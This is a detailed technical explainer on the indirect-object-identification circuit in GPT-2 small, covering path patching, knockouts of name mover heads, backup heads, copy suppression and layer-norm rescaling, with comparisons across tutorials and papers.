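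Wang and colleagues ran essentially the same test. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the five with the highest induction scores, and both were among the 20 heads that most promoted the correct next token. Heads 3.0 and 0.1 were among the top three for duplicate tokens, and 4.11 and 2.2 were the top two for previous tokens. Head 0.10, a weaker member of the duplicate token class, didn't show up in the test. On ordinary web text it attends strongly to the current token, and it looks back to an earlier copy when that token is a repeated name. The random-token test supports most of the labels for the early heads, but it would wrongly rule out a head that responds specifically to names.

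The notebook's text mislabels one of the induction heads. Its final comparison with the paper lists them as L5H0 and L6H9, but the code plots heads 65 and 81, counting all 144 heads from zero. With 12 heads per layer, 65 is 5 × 12 + 5, or head 5.5, and 81 is 6 × 12 + 9, or head 6.9. The notebook's patching results and the published circuit also point to 5.5, so "L5H0" is almost certainly a typo. A learner who takes head numbers from the text could end up studying a head with no known role in the task.

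### Why activation patching can't show the wiring

Activation patching identifies heads that matter, but it can't determine how they are connected. Head 7.9, for example, writes at END. The name movers in layers 9 and 10 could read its output directly, or heads 8.6 and 8.10 could read it first and pass on something different. Patching 7.9 gives a single score for all these routes.

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), a study of how the much larger model Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions, uses three components to illustrate the difference between total and direct effects. Component A affects B both directly and through C. Replacing A's output everywhere measures its total effect on B. To measure only the direct effect, the analyst replaces A's output where B receives it and lets C receive the original.

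Different wirings can give identical results under ordinary patching. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends path patching to tell a direct connection from one that runs through another component. It advises replicators to start with coarse patches, such as patching the residual stream, then move to finer ones, and finally use path patching to test which components interact. The notebook follows this sequence but stops before path patching. The Redwood team used path patching from the start.

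### The four forward passes

In the version of path patching by Wang and colleagues, one attention head is the sender. The receiver can be the queries, keys or values of some later heads, or the final residual stream. The original prompt is an IOI prompt, and the replacement is the matching ABC prompt with three unrelated names. For each pair of prompts, the method needs four passes through the model:

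1. Run the ABC prompt and save the activations.
2. Run the IOI prompt and save the activations.
3. Run the IOI prompt again with the sender's output from the ABC run. Freeze every other head at its output from the normal IOI run, but recompute the MLPs and layer norms. Save what the receiver would now get as input.
4. Run the IOI prompt once more, without the frozen heads, and insert the saved values at the receiver. Recompute everything that follows and measure the logit difference.

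The third pass isolates the direct route from head 7.9, the sender, to the queries of head 9.9, the receiver. Heads in between, such as 8.6, would normally react to the change in 7.9, but the analyst holds them at their original outputs so that the change reaches 9.9 without passing through another head. In the fourth pass, head 9.9 uses the altered queries, and all later components can respond. If the logit difference falls, this route normally helps the model produce the right answer.

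When the receiver is the final residual stream, the fourth pass only applies the last layer norm and the unembedding. The result is close to direct logit attribution, which counts only what the head itself writes. They differ because this method allows a "direct" route to run through MLPs, whose responses then count towards the sender's effect.

A single path patching experiment tests one link together with everything downstream of it, because the patched information spreads along every later route once it reaches the receiver. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) criticizes existing path patching techniques for this, describing them as removing a whole set of paths that share certain edges. It proposes IPE, a technique that isolates complete paths from the input encoding to the logits. On the IOI task, IPE recovered the circuit from the earlier work. This supports the published wiring,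 since IPE follows whole paths instead of adding one link at a time.

The other drawback is the amount of compute required. The first two passes run only once for each pair of prompts, but the last two must run again for every sender and every choice of receiver. The Redwood team averaged over more than 200 pairs. This is manageable in GPT-2 small, but *APP* (2025), which proposes a faster version of path patching, still describes circuit discovery as computationally intensive.

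Attribution patching is faster than ordinary activation patching because it estimates the effects of many patches from gradients instead of running each one. *RelP* (2025) uses IOI to test such shortcuts, checking their estimates against real activation patching on GPT-2 small and seven other models. Its prompts swap the subject and the indirect object, much as the notebook's do. Its own method, relevance patching, correlated strongly with the real results and was often clearly better than standard attribution patching, which is known to do badly on the residual stream. GPT-2 small is small enough that a learner has little reason to use an approximation.

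### Tracing the circuit backwards

Wang and colleagues started with the final residual stream as the receiver and tried every head as the sender. Patching any of the name movers (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) caused a large fall in the logit difference, and patching either of the negative name movers (10.7 and 11.10) caused a large rise. The notebook's logit attribution identified the same heads except for 10.0, so two rather different calculations agree on the main contributors.

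The researchers next asked what makes the name movers attend to IO. Another head could influence them through their queries, keys or values. The researchers set aside the values because the name movers appeared simply to copy the token they attend to, and the keys because IO comes before either name is repeated. They therefore path patched into the queries at END and identified four heads, 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. Patching all four at once made the name movers attend more to S1 and less to IO.

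This step relied partly on an argument about keys, which is persuasive for information about repetition because that information isn't available before S2. But the argument doesn't rule out heads that affect the keys in other ways, such as by marking a token as a name. The circuit may therefore lack heads that help with the task in general but not with the choice between the two names.

The four S-inhibition heads attend from END to S2 with an average weight of 0.51, and the researchers next looked for heads that influence the information they take from S2. Path patching into their values at S2 identified the duplicate token heads 0.1 and 3.0 and the induction heads 5.5 and 6.9. Patching into their keys added three weaker heads, 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9. Patching into their queries had no significant effect.

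The last step was to find the previous token heads that the induction heads rely on. Path patching into the induction heads' keys at the token after S1 identified 4.11 and 2.2, the two heads with the highest previous token scores on random text.

The researchers also tested what information the duplicate token and induction heads pass to the S-inhibition heads. They patched the outputs of these early heads with outputs from sentences in which the repeated name first appeared in a different position. This reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. When they changed the repeated name but kept its position, the drop was less than 8% as large. The early heads therefore seem to supply the location of the repeated name and very little about its identity. The S-inhibition heads can presumably get the identity directly from S2, where the name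 itself appears.

A simple sum describes how the two kinds of information combine at the S-inhibition heads. The logit difference is approximately

2.31 × S_pos + 0.99 × S_tok

where S_pos is 1 for the original location and −1 for the swapped one. S_tok is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the other name in the sentence. The average error is 7% of the normal logit difference, so location counts for more than twice as much as identity. The location also appears to be relative. When the researchers took the patched outputs from sentences with longer openings, while keeping the distance between S1 and S2, the logit difference barely changed, from 3.56 to 3.57.

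The evidence is weaker for heads earlier in the circuit. The researchers didn't examine the duplicate token heads' weights to confirm that they match identical tokens and copy positions. They also didn't work out how induction heads, which normally help to predict the next token, come to supply a location. They said they lacked the time for these checks. A replicator can therefore be more confident about what head 9.9 does than about what head 5.5 does.

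This backward search was regular enough to automate. ACDC, the algorithm in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), starts at the output, keeps the incoming connections that affect the chosen metric, and repeats the procedure for the components those connections come from. Because the algorithm determines which connections to test, researchers don't have to justify skipping the name movers' keys, but they still have to choose the prompts, the metric and the threshold for keeping a connection.

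### What the quick rerun recovered

The notebook found 11 of the 26 heads before it turned to knockouts:

| Class | Found by the notebook | Not found | Likely reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9 | 10.0 | Smaller contribution to the logits |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | None | |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | None | |
| Duplicate token | 3.0 | 0.1, 0.10 | Small or opposing effects |
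| Induction | 5.5, 6.9 | 5.8, 5.9 | Weak effects, mostly through keys |
| Previous token | None | 2.2, 4.11 | Same output in both runs |
| Backup name mover | None | All eight | Minor role while the name movers work |

Nanda attributes the gaps to his focus on the most important heads, which is a fair explanation for 10.0, 5.8 and 5.9. He picked heads from heatmaps and looked closely at the ten with the largest effects, so he was unlikely to include minor members of a class. Head 5.8 gives the token after S1 less than a tenth of its attention, which is easy to miss in a plot.

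The notebook's patching experiment misses the previous token heads because they act at the token after S1, which comes before S2, and everything before S2 is identical in the clean and corrupted runs. Patching their output there replaces it with an exact copy, so the experiment would show no effect from heads 2.2 and 4.11 even if they were essential to the task. The Redwood team's ABC prompts change all the names, so the heads' output at that token changes too, and path patching can detect it.

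The notebook's test on random tokens, which is separate from the patching experiments, does provide evidence about one of these heads. The small corner of the results that the notebook prints includes head 2.2, with a previous token score of 0.482, meaning that the head gives almost half of its attention to the preceding token. Someone who knew that induction heads depend on previous token heads could have used this test to list candidates, and then used path patching to check which of them the IOI circuit relies on.

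Head 0.1 doesn't stand out in the notebook, possibly because ordinary activation patching adds together effects that oppose each other. In the paper, both 0.1 and 3.0 help the right answer through the *values* of the S-inhibition heads and work against it through their *keys*. A head with substantial effects along both routes can therefore have a small total effect, although 3.0 has the same opposing effects and does stand out in the notebook. Path patching measures each route separately, so it can find a connection even when the head's total effect is close to zero.

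## Removing the name movers and finding the backup heads

Logit attribution and activation patching examine GPT-2 small while its name movers are working, when the backup name movers add little to the answer. Wang and colleagues report in *Interpretability in the Wild* that each type of head in the circuit had several copies, so they wondered whether they had missed some name movers. They removed all three known ones at once to find out, and came across the backup name movers.

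### The triple knockout

The experiment has five steps:

1. Run IOI prompts through the intact model and record the average logit difference, which is 3.56.
2. Run ABC prompts and average the outputs of heads 9.9, 9.6 and 10.0 separately for each template.
3. Run the IOI prompts again with these averages in place of the three heads' outputs, and record the new logit difference.
4. Keep the three heads ablated and path patch every other head to the final residual stream, one at a time, to measure its direct effect on the logits.
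5. Compare these direct effects with the same heads' effects in the intact model.

Each average in step 2 must come from a single template because the same position can hold a verb in one template and a conjunction in another. Mixing templates would remove grammatical information along with the names. A name mover's average output within one template can still indicate that a name comes next, but not which name.

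In step 3, the logit difference fell by only 5%, to roughly 3.4, so "Mary" was still about 29 times as probable as "John". This is surprising because the researchers had removed the heads that most directly promote the right name and left both negative name movers running. Judging by simple subtraction, the model should have done far worse, and might even have preferred the wrong name.

Path patching the ablated model showed that heads that had slightly favoured IO before the knockout were now the main contributors to the answer. Both negative name movers also worked less strongly against IO, and head 10.7 even began to favour it. A replication should therefore compare all the heads before and after the knockout, because a head can raise the logit difference just by suppressing IO less.

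Step 4 is easy to get wrong in code. Path patching takes several passes through the model, and the name movers must stay knocked out in all of them. If they are active again in the last pass, the result reflects a mixture of the intact and ablated models.

### Choosing the eight heads

After the knockout, the heads with positive direct effects included some S-inhibition heads. Wang and colleagues excluded every head that already belonged to another class and kept those with an effect above 2% (roughly 0.07 on a logit difference of about 3.5), which left eight. They call this choice arbitrary and say the exact selection makes little difference to the circuit's behaviour. According to TransformerLens, a later version of the paper added head 9.0 to the list and removed 11.3.

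Only four of the eight backup name movers resemble a name mover such as head 9.9 before the knockout. The table shows how all eight behave in the intact model. Its last column comes from a later experiment, in which the researchers ablated everything outside the circuit and then removed the circuit's own heads cumulatively, starting with the name movers.

| Head | Attention from END before the knockout | What it writes before the knockout | Fall in logit difference on removal |
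|---|---|---|---|
| 10.10 | Like a name mover, mainly to IO | Mainly IO | 0.23 |
| 10.6 | Like a name mover, mainly to IO | Mainly IO | 0.23 |
| 10.1 | Like a name mover, mainly to IO | Mainly IO | 0.12 |
| 9.0 | Like a name mover, mainly to IO | Mainly IO | 0.04 |
| 10.2 | Equally to IO and S1 | Both names | 0.16 |
| 11.9 | Equally to IO and S1 | Both names | 0.04 |
| 11.2 | More to S1 | Mainly S | 0.42 |
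| 9.7 | To S2 | Writes negatively | 0.14 |

The figures for heads 9.0 and 11.9 aren't quite comparable with the others, because the researchers had also removed the negative name movers before testing those two.

In the sentence about Mary and John, head 10.2 copies both names. This raises both logits, so most of its effect cancels in the logit difference, and a search using this metric would tend to miss it. Head 11.2 copies "John", the wrong answer. If it still did so after the knockout, removing it would raise the logit difference. Instead, removing it caused the largest fall of any backup head, so its contribution must have changed once the name movers were gone. Head 9.0 resembles a name mover in the intact model but hardly matters after the knockout. Such resemblance is therefore a poor guide to how much a head helps once the name movers are removed.

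The paper's two descriptions of head 9.7 are hard to reconcile. In the main text, the researchers suggest that the head tracks and copies the subject of the clause, here "John" at S2. In the appendix, they report that it attends to S2 and writes negatively. This could mean that it lowers the logit of "John", which would help the right answer, or that it lowers the logit difference by promoting "John", which would hurt the right answer.

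The model's architecture favours the first reading. Heads in the same layer run in parallel and head 10.0 comes later, so removing 9.9, 9.6 and 10.0 can't change what head 9.7 receives or writes. The researchers listed 9.7 because it helped after the knockout, so it was probably already lowering the logit of "John". This isn't quite conclusive, because their measure of direct effect includes routes through later MLPs, which can respond to the knockout. A replicator could check by measuring the head's contribution to each name's logit separately.

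Head 9.0 can't change its output in response to the knockout either, for the same reason. The selection rule used only the size of a head's effect after the knockout, not how much that effect had grown, so the list can include heads that always helped a little as well as heads that take over. The heads in layer 10 can respond to the loss of 9.9 and 9.6 but not of 10.0, while 11.2 and 11.9 can respond to the loss of all three.

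The backup heads also affect the model's output when nothing is ablated. On the repeated random tokens that Wang and colleagues used to test the early heads, most of the name movers, backups and negative name movers affected the score of the correct next token, with the negative ones lowering it. Wang and colleagues write in their introduction that the backup heads copy names only when the regular name movers are ablated. This is a reasonable summary of the surprising result, but it overstates how much the heads' activity depends on ablation.

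### Removing one head in the TransformerLens demo

The last part of the TransformerLens demo shows the same effect with a much smaller experiment. It removes only head 9.9, the head with the largest direct contribution, and only at END. It replaces the head's output with zeros instead of an average over ABC prompts, by setting the head's weighted mixture of values to zero just before applying W_O. The head therefore adds nothing to the residual stream at that position. The experiment uses the same eight prompts as the demo's earlier steps.

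The results are:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Logit difference before the ablation | 3.55 |
| Direct contribution of head 9.9 | 2.99 |
| Logit difference predicted after the ablation | 0.57 |
| Logit difference measured after the ablation | 2.92 |

The prediction is the original logit difference minus the head's direct contribution; the 0.01 discrepancy is due to rounding. At the predicted logit difference, "Mary" would be less than twice as probable as "John" on a typical prompt. In the actual ablated run, the logit difference averages 2.92, which makes the correct name more than 18 times as probable as the other name.

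The demo's text gives the final value as 2.99, but its printed output gives 2.92. The next line of the output shows 2.99 as the head's direct contribution, so the value in the text looks like a copying error. A learner who gets 2.92 has reproduced the experiment correctly.

The way the code applies the ablation may also cause confusion. The code attaches a function, called a hook, that replaces the head's values during the run. By default, the command that runs the model and saves its activations removes every hook when it finishes. Anyone who runs the model again for another measurement has to reattach the hook. Otherwise, the new numbers will come from the intact model, with no error message.

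Removing one head lowered the logit difference by 18% in the demo, while removing three lowered it by 5% in the paper. The experiments used different prompts and forms of ablation, so the results don't conflict. Nanda treats his result as only suggestive because zero ablation has known drawbacks.

### Measuring the compensation

The gap between prediction and measurement gives a simple measure of how much the rest of the model makes up for a missing head. Compensation is the drop predicted from direct effects minus the drop observed:

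compensation = D − (L_before − L_after)

D is the combined direct contribution of the ablated heads, and L is the logit difference. For the demo,

compensation = 2.99 − (3.55 − 2.92) = 2.99 − 0.63 = 2.36

The model has made up for about 79% of the lost contribution. A compensation of zero would mean the logit difference fell exactly as far as predicted, and a value equal to D would mean it didn't fall at all. The value can also be negative if later components do worse without the head.

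With mean ablation, the replacement may favour one of the two names. If it does, D should be the head's normal contribution minus its replacement's contribution. Averages over many randomly chosen names probably favour neither by much, but this is easy to check.

To find the source of the 2.36, Nanda repeated the direct logit attribution in the ablated run and plotted each head's new contribution against its old one. Most heads' contributions changed little. Head 10.7's contribution became less negative by about 1, and head 10.10's became more positive by about 0.8. Together these two changes account for roughly three quarters of the compensation, and smaller changes elsewhere make up the rest.

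The largest single change thus comes from head 10.7, a negative name mover that isn't on the list of backups. It contributed roughly −1.9 before the ablation, so it must still contribute about −0.9 afterwards. In the triple knockout, its contribution became positive. The contribution rose in both experiments, but a learner who removes only 9.9 shouldn't expect it to change sign.

Rescaling by the final layer normalisation is too small to explain this change. The final vector is a little smaller without head 9.9, so dividing by its standard deviation makes the remaining contributions a little larger. Nanda measured an average increase of 4.2%. The remaining contributions add up to only 0.57, so this adds about 0.02, which is negligible next to 2.36. Rescaling would also have made head 10.7's contribution more negative, but it became less negative.

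The demo ends with a question for readers about why these heads change their behaviour. Wang and colleagues guessed that the model learned to keep working when parts are missing because training randomly switched some of them off.

### The backup heads in ARENA

ARENA leaves the backup heads to the bonus section of its IOI exercises, and learners who do only the study guide's required work never remove a name mover. They can still describe the backup effect correctly without having seen it, because the guide's lesson, *The IOI circuit & activation patching*, explains that the backup heads partly take over when someone ablates the main name movers.

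Learners who continue to path patching can already measure each head's direct effect on the logits. To run the paper's version, they only have to hold the three name movers at their average outputs and repeat the measurement. This is a better exercise than the demo's single ablation because it produces a list of candidate backup heads and requires learners to choose their own cut-off.

### Ablating heads one at a time

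The common method of ablating each head in turn and ranking heads' importance by the damage is misleading on this circuit. By direct logit attribution, head 9.9 supplies 84% of the demo's logit difference, yet removing it reduces that difference by only 18%. Both figures are correct. The first measures what the head writes in a normal run, and the second measures how much worse the model does without it. Replicators who report only the second will greatly understate the head's role in the normal computation.

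The opposite mistake is to dismiss a head because removing it from the intact model has little effect. Head 10.10 looks minor while head 9.9 is intact, but becomes one of the main sources of the answer when 9.9 is removed. Ablating 10.10 alone would not reveal this.

The order of removal can also affect the ranking. When Wang and colleagues ablated everything outside the circuit and then removed the name movers cumulatively, the logit difference went as follows:

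| Heads removed so far | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| None | 2.62 |
| 9.9 | 2.26 |
| 9.9 and 10.0 | 1.91 |
| 9.9, 10.0 and 9.6 | 2.11 |
| The same three and six backup heads | 0.81 |

Removing head 9.6 raised the score from 1.91 to 2.11. This doesn't show that 9.6 harms the model's performance, because path patching in the intact model found that it strongly promotes the right name. Removing all three name movers lowered the score by only 0.51, and removing six backup heads afterwards lowered it by another 1.30. These drops don't rank the heads by importance, because the researchers removed the backups when little else was left to supply the answer. If they had removed the backups first, removing the name movers would probably have caused the larger drop.

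Testing every combination of heads is impractical, since GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 sets of three, and a larger model has far more. Direct logit attribution is a good way to start choosing which heads to remove together. If several heads write the same name at the same position, replicators should ablate them both individually and as a group. If the drop is much smaller than the heads' combined direct contribution, replicators should repeat the attribution in the ablated model and look for later heads that have changed.

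Group ablation results also need careful interpretation because they come from a damaged model. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that removing components reveals a different structure from the one in the intact model, which complicates the search for a complete mechanism. The triple knockout is good evidence that head 10.10 can supply the answer without the name movers, but measuring how much it contributes on an ordinary prompt requires the intact model.

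## Why the backup heads take over

Researchers have offered several explanations for why later heads make up for missing name movers. Some describe what happens inside the model during a single run, such as a head that stops suppressing a name. Others explain why training produced a model that behaves this way. Both kinds can be true at once, so evidence for one explanation doesn't always count against another.

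### Dropout

*Interpretability in the Wild* hypothesizes that the backup heads take over because of dropout, a training technique that sets randomly chosen activations to zero at each step. The paper calls for more work on this explanation.

If dropout is the cause, models trained without it should show little compensation. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played. On each prompt, they replaced one layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured how this changed every later layer's direct effect on the top answer. In one example, attention layer 20 contributed much more to the answer after they ablated attention layer 18. They named this compensation the Hydra effect.

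At the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, later changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. Only part of this came from other attention layers. Late MLPs in this model often lower the logit of the top answer, and they lowered it less once the attention layer that promoted it was ablated. When layer 23 of 32 was ablated, almost all of the compensation came from these MLPs.

McGrath and colleagues show that a model trained without dropout can still compensate, which is enough to reject dropout as a general explanation. They conclude that this disproves the dropout hypothesis, but dropout could still have strengthened the effect in GPT-2 small, which is a different model doing a different task. The direct test would be to train two copies of GPT-2 small, one with dropout and one without, and remove the name movers from both.

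It is puzzling that a model trained without dropout would use parameters to compensate for damage that never occurs in normal use. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training sometimes breaks components, a kind of "natural dropout" that would favor having backups. A simpler possibility is that the compensating components have some other function, and compensation is a side effect.

### Copy suppression

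Head 10.7, the stronger of the two negative name movers, is the best example of such a side effect. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied what this head does on ordinary web text and found a process with three steps:

1. Earlier components predict a word that already appears in the text. After "All's fair in love and", for instance, they predict "love".
2. Head 10.7 attends back to the earlier "love".
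3. The head lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for other words, such as "war".

The input to head 10.7 includes the model's current prediction. In the IOI sentence, name mover heads 9.9 and 9.6 write "Mary" into the residual stream at END. This forms a query in head 10.7 that matches the earlier "Mary", so the head attends there and lowers that name's logit. Without 9.9 and 9.6, the prediction of "Mary" is weaker, so head 10.7 attends to the name less and lowers its logit by less. The logit difference then falls by less than the name movers' direct contribution.

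The head's weights and its behavior on web text support this account, and they give much broader evidence than the IOI prompts alone could. McDougall and colleagues calculated what the head would write if it attended to each token in the vocabulary. For 84.7% of tokens, the attended token was among the ten whose logits fell most. They also calculated which token the head would attend to most if the model were predicting a given token, and for 95.7% of the vocabulary it was the predicted token itself. When they deleted everything the head does except copy suppression, the head kept 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions across web text.

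To find out how much of the compensation in IOI comes from copy suppression, the researchers ablated the name movers and measured each later head's direct contribution before and after. A head's share is

share = (its contribution after − before) / (the sum of these changes over all later components)

McDougall and colleagues report that heads 10.7 and 11.10 account for 39% of the total rise in later components' contributions. If that total were 2 logits, the two heads' contributions would have risen by 0.78. In the TransformerLens demo, head 10.7 alone accounts for roughly 42% of the compensation. The comparison is loose because the demo removes only head 9.9, but it suggests that the 39% figure doesn't depend on one particular set-up.

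The two negative heads also compensate for each other. Once head 10.7 has suppressed a name, less of the prediction remains for 11.10 to suppress. Ablating 10.7 should therefore make 11.10 suppress the name more strongly.

Most of the other 61% comes from the backup heads, which respond differently to the name movers. When a name mover promotes "Mary", the negative heads attend to "Mary" more and lower its logit. The backup heads attend to it less, and they raise the logit of whatever name they attend to. Removing the name movers therefore raises the right answer's logit, because the negative heads suppress it less and the backup heads copy it more.

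McDougall and colleagues could explain what triggers the negative heads better than they could explain what triggers the backup heads. From the signal that reaches the later heads' queries, they removed only the part that directly raises the logit of the indirect object. This had little effect on most backup heads, so the name movers must write something else that suppresses them, which the researchers did not identify.

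Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, carried out a similar accounting on GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model. They removed its main name-copying heads and divided the result as

fall in logit difference = D − R − B − N

Here D is the direct contribution of the removed heads, R is the released suppression, B is the net change in all other heads and MLPs, and N is the effect of the final normalisation. With ten heads removed, the compensation was 0.97 logits, of which 0.32 came from R and 0.51 from B, leaving about 0.14 for N. Released suppression thus made up about a third of the compensation, close to its share in GPT-2 small.

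Reduced copy suppression can compensate only until the suppressing heads stop subtracting altogether. In GPT-2 XL these heads normally subtract 0.41 logits, and removing ten heads had already eliminated more than three quarters of that. When the researchers removed twenty or more, the other components compensated at least twice as much as the reduced suppression did.

McDougall and colleagues also found copy suppression in Pythia, a family of open models trained without dropout, but it was weaker there. They couldn't attribute this to the lack of dropout because Pythia, unlike GPT-2, also uses separate matrices to encode tokens and to produce logits.

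### Rescaling by the final layer norm

Part of the apparent compensation may come from the final layer norm rather than from later heads or MLPs. If an ablation shrinks the final residual stream, the layer norm amplifies whatever remains in it.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give the resulting change in the correct token's logit as

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

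S and S′ are the scaling factors before and after the ablation, and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the correct name has a logit of 12, of which the ablated head supplied 0.5, and the scaling factor falls from 20.4 to 20. The ratio S/S′ is then 1.02, so

Δlogit = 0.02 × 12 − 1.02 × 0.5 = 0.24 − 0.51 = −0.27

Without rescaling, the logit would have fallen by 0.5. A 2% change in scale therefore made up for almost half the loss, although no later component changed its output.

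The vector usually shrinks. A head that strongly predicts the right token tends to write in the same direction as other components that predict it, so its output lengthens the vector, while an unrelated replacement generally doesn't. Rushing and Nanda checked one head in Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. S was larger than S′ on 90.7% of those tokens with resample ablation and on all of them with zero ablation.

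Their main estimate of the rescaling effect is about 30%, but they describe that percentage in two ways. They measure it as a share of the ablated head's *direct effect*, but in their discussion they call it a share of the *self-repair*, which is usually smaller. They also limited each token's value to between 0 and 100%, so tokens where rescaling made the damage worse counted as zero. They advise readers to treat the figure as a sign that the effect exists rather than as a precise estimate.

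The 30% doesn't apply to IOI, because Rushing and Nanda measured the logit of a single correct token, while IOI researchers measure the difference between two logits. Suppose that in the example above the wrong name has a logit of 9. The logit difference starts at 3, and losing the head's 0.5 would reduce it to 2.5. Rescaling multiplies this by 1.02, giving 2.55. This recovers only 0.05 of the lost 0.5, or 10%, because rescaling also raises the wrong name's logit.

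In the TransformerLens demo, rescaling accounted for less than 1% of the compensation. It matters somewhat more in GPT-2 XL, but Gupta and colleagues found that it never contributed more than 0.21 logits there. Replicators can eliminate this contribution by holding the scaling factor at its original value during the ablation.

Rushing and Nanda also found individual MLP neurons that work much like copy suppression. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The neurons that did this varied greatly between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16% of the tokens they examined.

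### Varying the name movers by degrees

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) proposes that in all these cases, later components already work against an earlier signal in the intact model, and an ablation merely releases that opposition. An ordinary ablation can't test this because it compares only two states. A head that switches on when the name movers fail could give the same two measurements as one that always responds in proportion to their signal.

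They therefore weakened the signal by degrees. Most of their experiments use larger models that judge statements true or false, but they also tested the idea on IOI in GPT-2 small. They made pairs of prompts from the same template with the two names exchanged, and set the activity of heads 9.6 and 9.9 to

a(λ) = m + λ × (a_original − a_partner) / 2

where m is the midpoint between the heads' activity on the two prompts. The dose λ is 1 in the normal run. At 0 the signal favours neither name, and at −1 it is the signal from the partner prompt, which favours the wrong name. The researchers tested seven doses, from ½ down to −7, with 300 prompt pairs at each. Doses below −1 push the heads beyond the activity that either prompt produces.

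At each dose they measured how much every other head supported the right name. They replaced the head's output with the one it gives on the partner prompt, with the name movers set to the matching dose there, and recorded how far the logit difference fell. They then fitted a straight line,

contribution = own + γλ

using only the measurements at 1, 0 and −1. The slope γ shows how the head responds to the name movers. If it is negative, the head contributes more as their signal weakens, and Ahmad and colleagues call the head a counterweight. If it is positive, they call it a relay.

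Ten of the heads they studied are in layers 10 and 11, where a change to heads 9.6 and 9.9 can reach them:

| Head | Class in the published circuit | Slope γ (standard error) | Follows the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −0.886 (0.021) | Yes |
| 11.2 | Backup name mover | −0.127 (0.010) | Yes |
| 10.2 | Backup name mover | −0.084 (0.006) | Yes |
| 11.6 | None | −0.058 (0.005) | Yes |
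| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.055 (0.012) | Yes |
| 11.10 | Negative name mover | −0.035 (0.025) | No |
| 11.9 | Backup name mover | −0.018 (0.002) | Yes |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | −0.018 (0.007) | Yes |
| 10.6 | Backup name mover | −0.012 (0.007) | No |
| 10.1 | Backup name mover | −0.004 (0.006) | No |

Ahmad and colleagues label head 11.6 a backup name mover and attribute the label to Wang and colleagues, whose published list of eight backups does not include it. Four of the six published backups that the change can reach follow the rule.

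A head passes if its slope differs reliably from zero and its response can be fitted without a curve. Seven of the ten pass, all with negative slopes. The lines also predicted the measurements at doses of ½ and −½, which the researchers had left out of the fit. Of the 40 averages at these doses, only two were more than two standard errors from the prediction, both for head 10.7. Because these doses lie between the fitted ones, the agreement shows that the response is smooth, but it doesn't show that a straight line describes the response better than a gentle curve. Beyond −1, most of the heads' responses level off and depart from their lines.

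Head 11.10 probably fails because it responds to the name movers largely through head 10.7, which is changing at the same time. When the researchers controlled 10.7 along with the name movers, the response of 11.10 became almost perfectly linear and its slope nearly quadrupled.

For comparison, they measured ten heads in layer 8 and earlier, and none passed. Six didn't move at all, and the slopes of the other four were typically about an eighth as large as those of the later heads. This comparison mainly checks the measurement, since these heads can't react to a change in layer 9. The check is a little fragile, because without the measurement from the normal run, head 8.10 passes and two of the later heads no longer do.

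The evidence for calling head 10.7 a counterweight is strong. Based on its slope, its contribution rises by about 0.89 logits when the name movers stop favouring either name, close to the rise of about 1 in the TransformerLens demo. Its slope is also seven times the next largest. This is what copy suppression predicts. The graded response also shows that head 10.7 responds to changes in the name movers' output even when they haven't failed.

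The case is much weaker for the backup heads, partly because Ahmad and colleagues define a counterweight by its negative slope. A negative slope means only that a head contributes more as the name movers' signal weakens, which we would also expect of a backup that takes over gradually. Head 10.0 counts as a counterweight by this definition, although it is a name mover and promotes the right answer in the intact model.

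The backup heads' slopes are also surprisingly small. At a dose of 0, head 10.10 contributes about 0.02 logits more than normal. In the demo, its direct contribution rose by about 0.8 when Nanda removed head 9.9. The two experiments measure contributions differently, but that is unlikely to explain a more than fortyfold difference.

A more likely reason is that a dose of 0 sets the name movers' output to the midpoint between copying "Mary" and copying "John", so the later layers still receive a mixture of both names. Only the information about *which* name to choose is gone. Zero ablation also removes any sign that a name has been copied, and a backup head may respond mainly to that loss. This would fit McDougall and colleagues' finding that the backups barely react when the name movers stop promoting the indirect object directly.

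Ahmad and colleagues argue that mean ablation is simply another dose. They measured its dose as very near 0 on average, although for head 9.6 it falls outside the range from −1 to 1 on 40% of prompt pairs. But their scale measures only the contrast between the two names, so two interventions can have the same dose and still differ in whether the name movers write any name. The study therefore doesn't rule out a backup response that appears only when the name movers' whole output is missing.

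### What "backup" can mean

Calling a head a backup can mean that its output changes after an ablation, that this change helps restore the answer, or that training produced the head for this purpose, and each of these claims needs its own evidence.

A change in a head's output is the easiest to establish, by comparing its output in the two runs. The outputs of heads 9.0 and 9.7 don't change, because these heads come too early to respond to the loss of the name movers. They can still matter more after the knockout if later layers use their output differently.

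A further experiment is needed to show that the change restores the answer, because later components may cancel a head's larger contribution. Gong, Lu and colleagues ran one on GPT-2 small in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026). Removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 0.28, from 2.57. They then looked for heads whose removal did more damage once the name movers were gone. When they kept the name movers out and held these heads at their outputs from the intact model, the logit difference fell sharply, so the changes in these heads' outputs do restore much of the answer.

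Their search also recovered most of the published list of backup heads. A randomly chosen published backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head about 94% of the time, compared with 60% when the ranking uses ordinary single ablations. As a control, Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage at similar depths, and the figure dropped to 40%, slightly worse than chance. The backup heads therefore respond to the loss of the name movers in particular rather than to damage in general.

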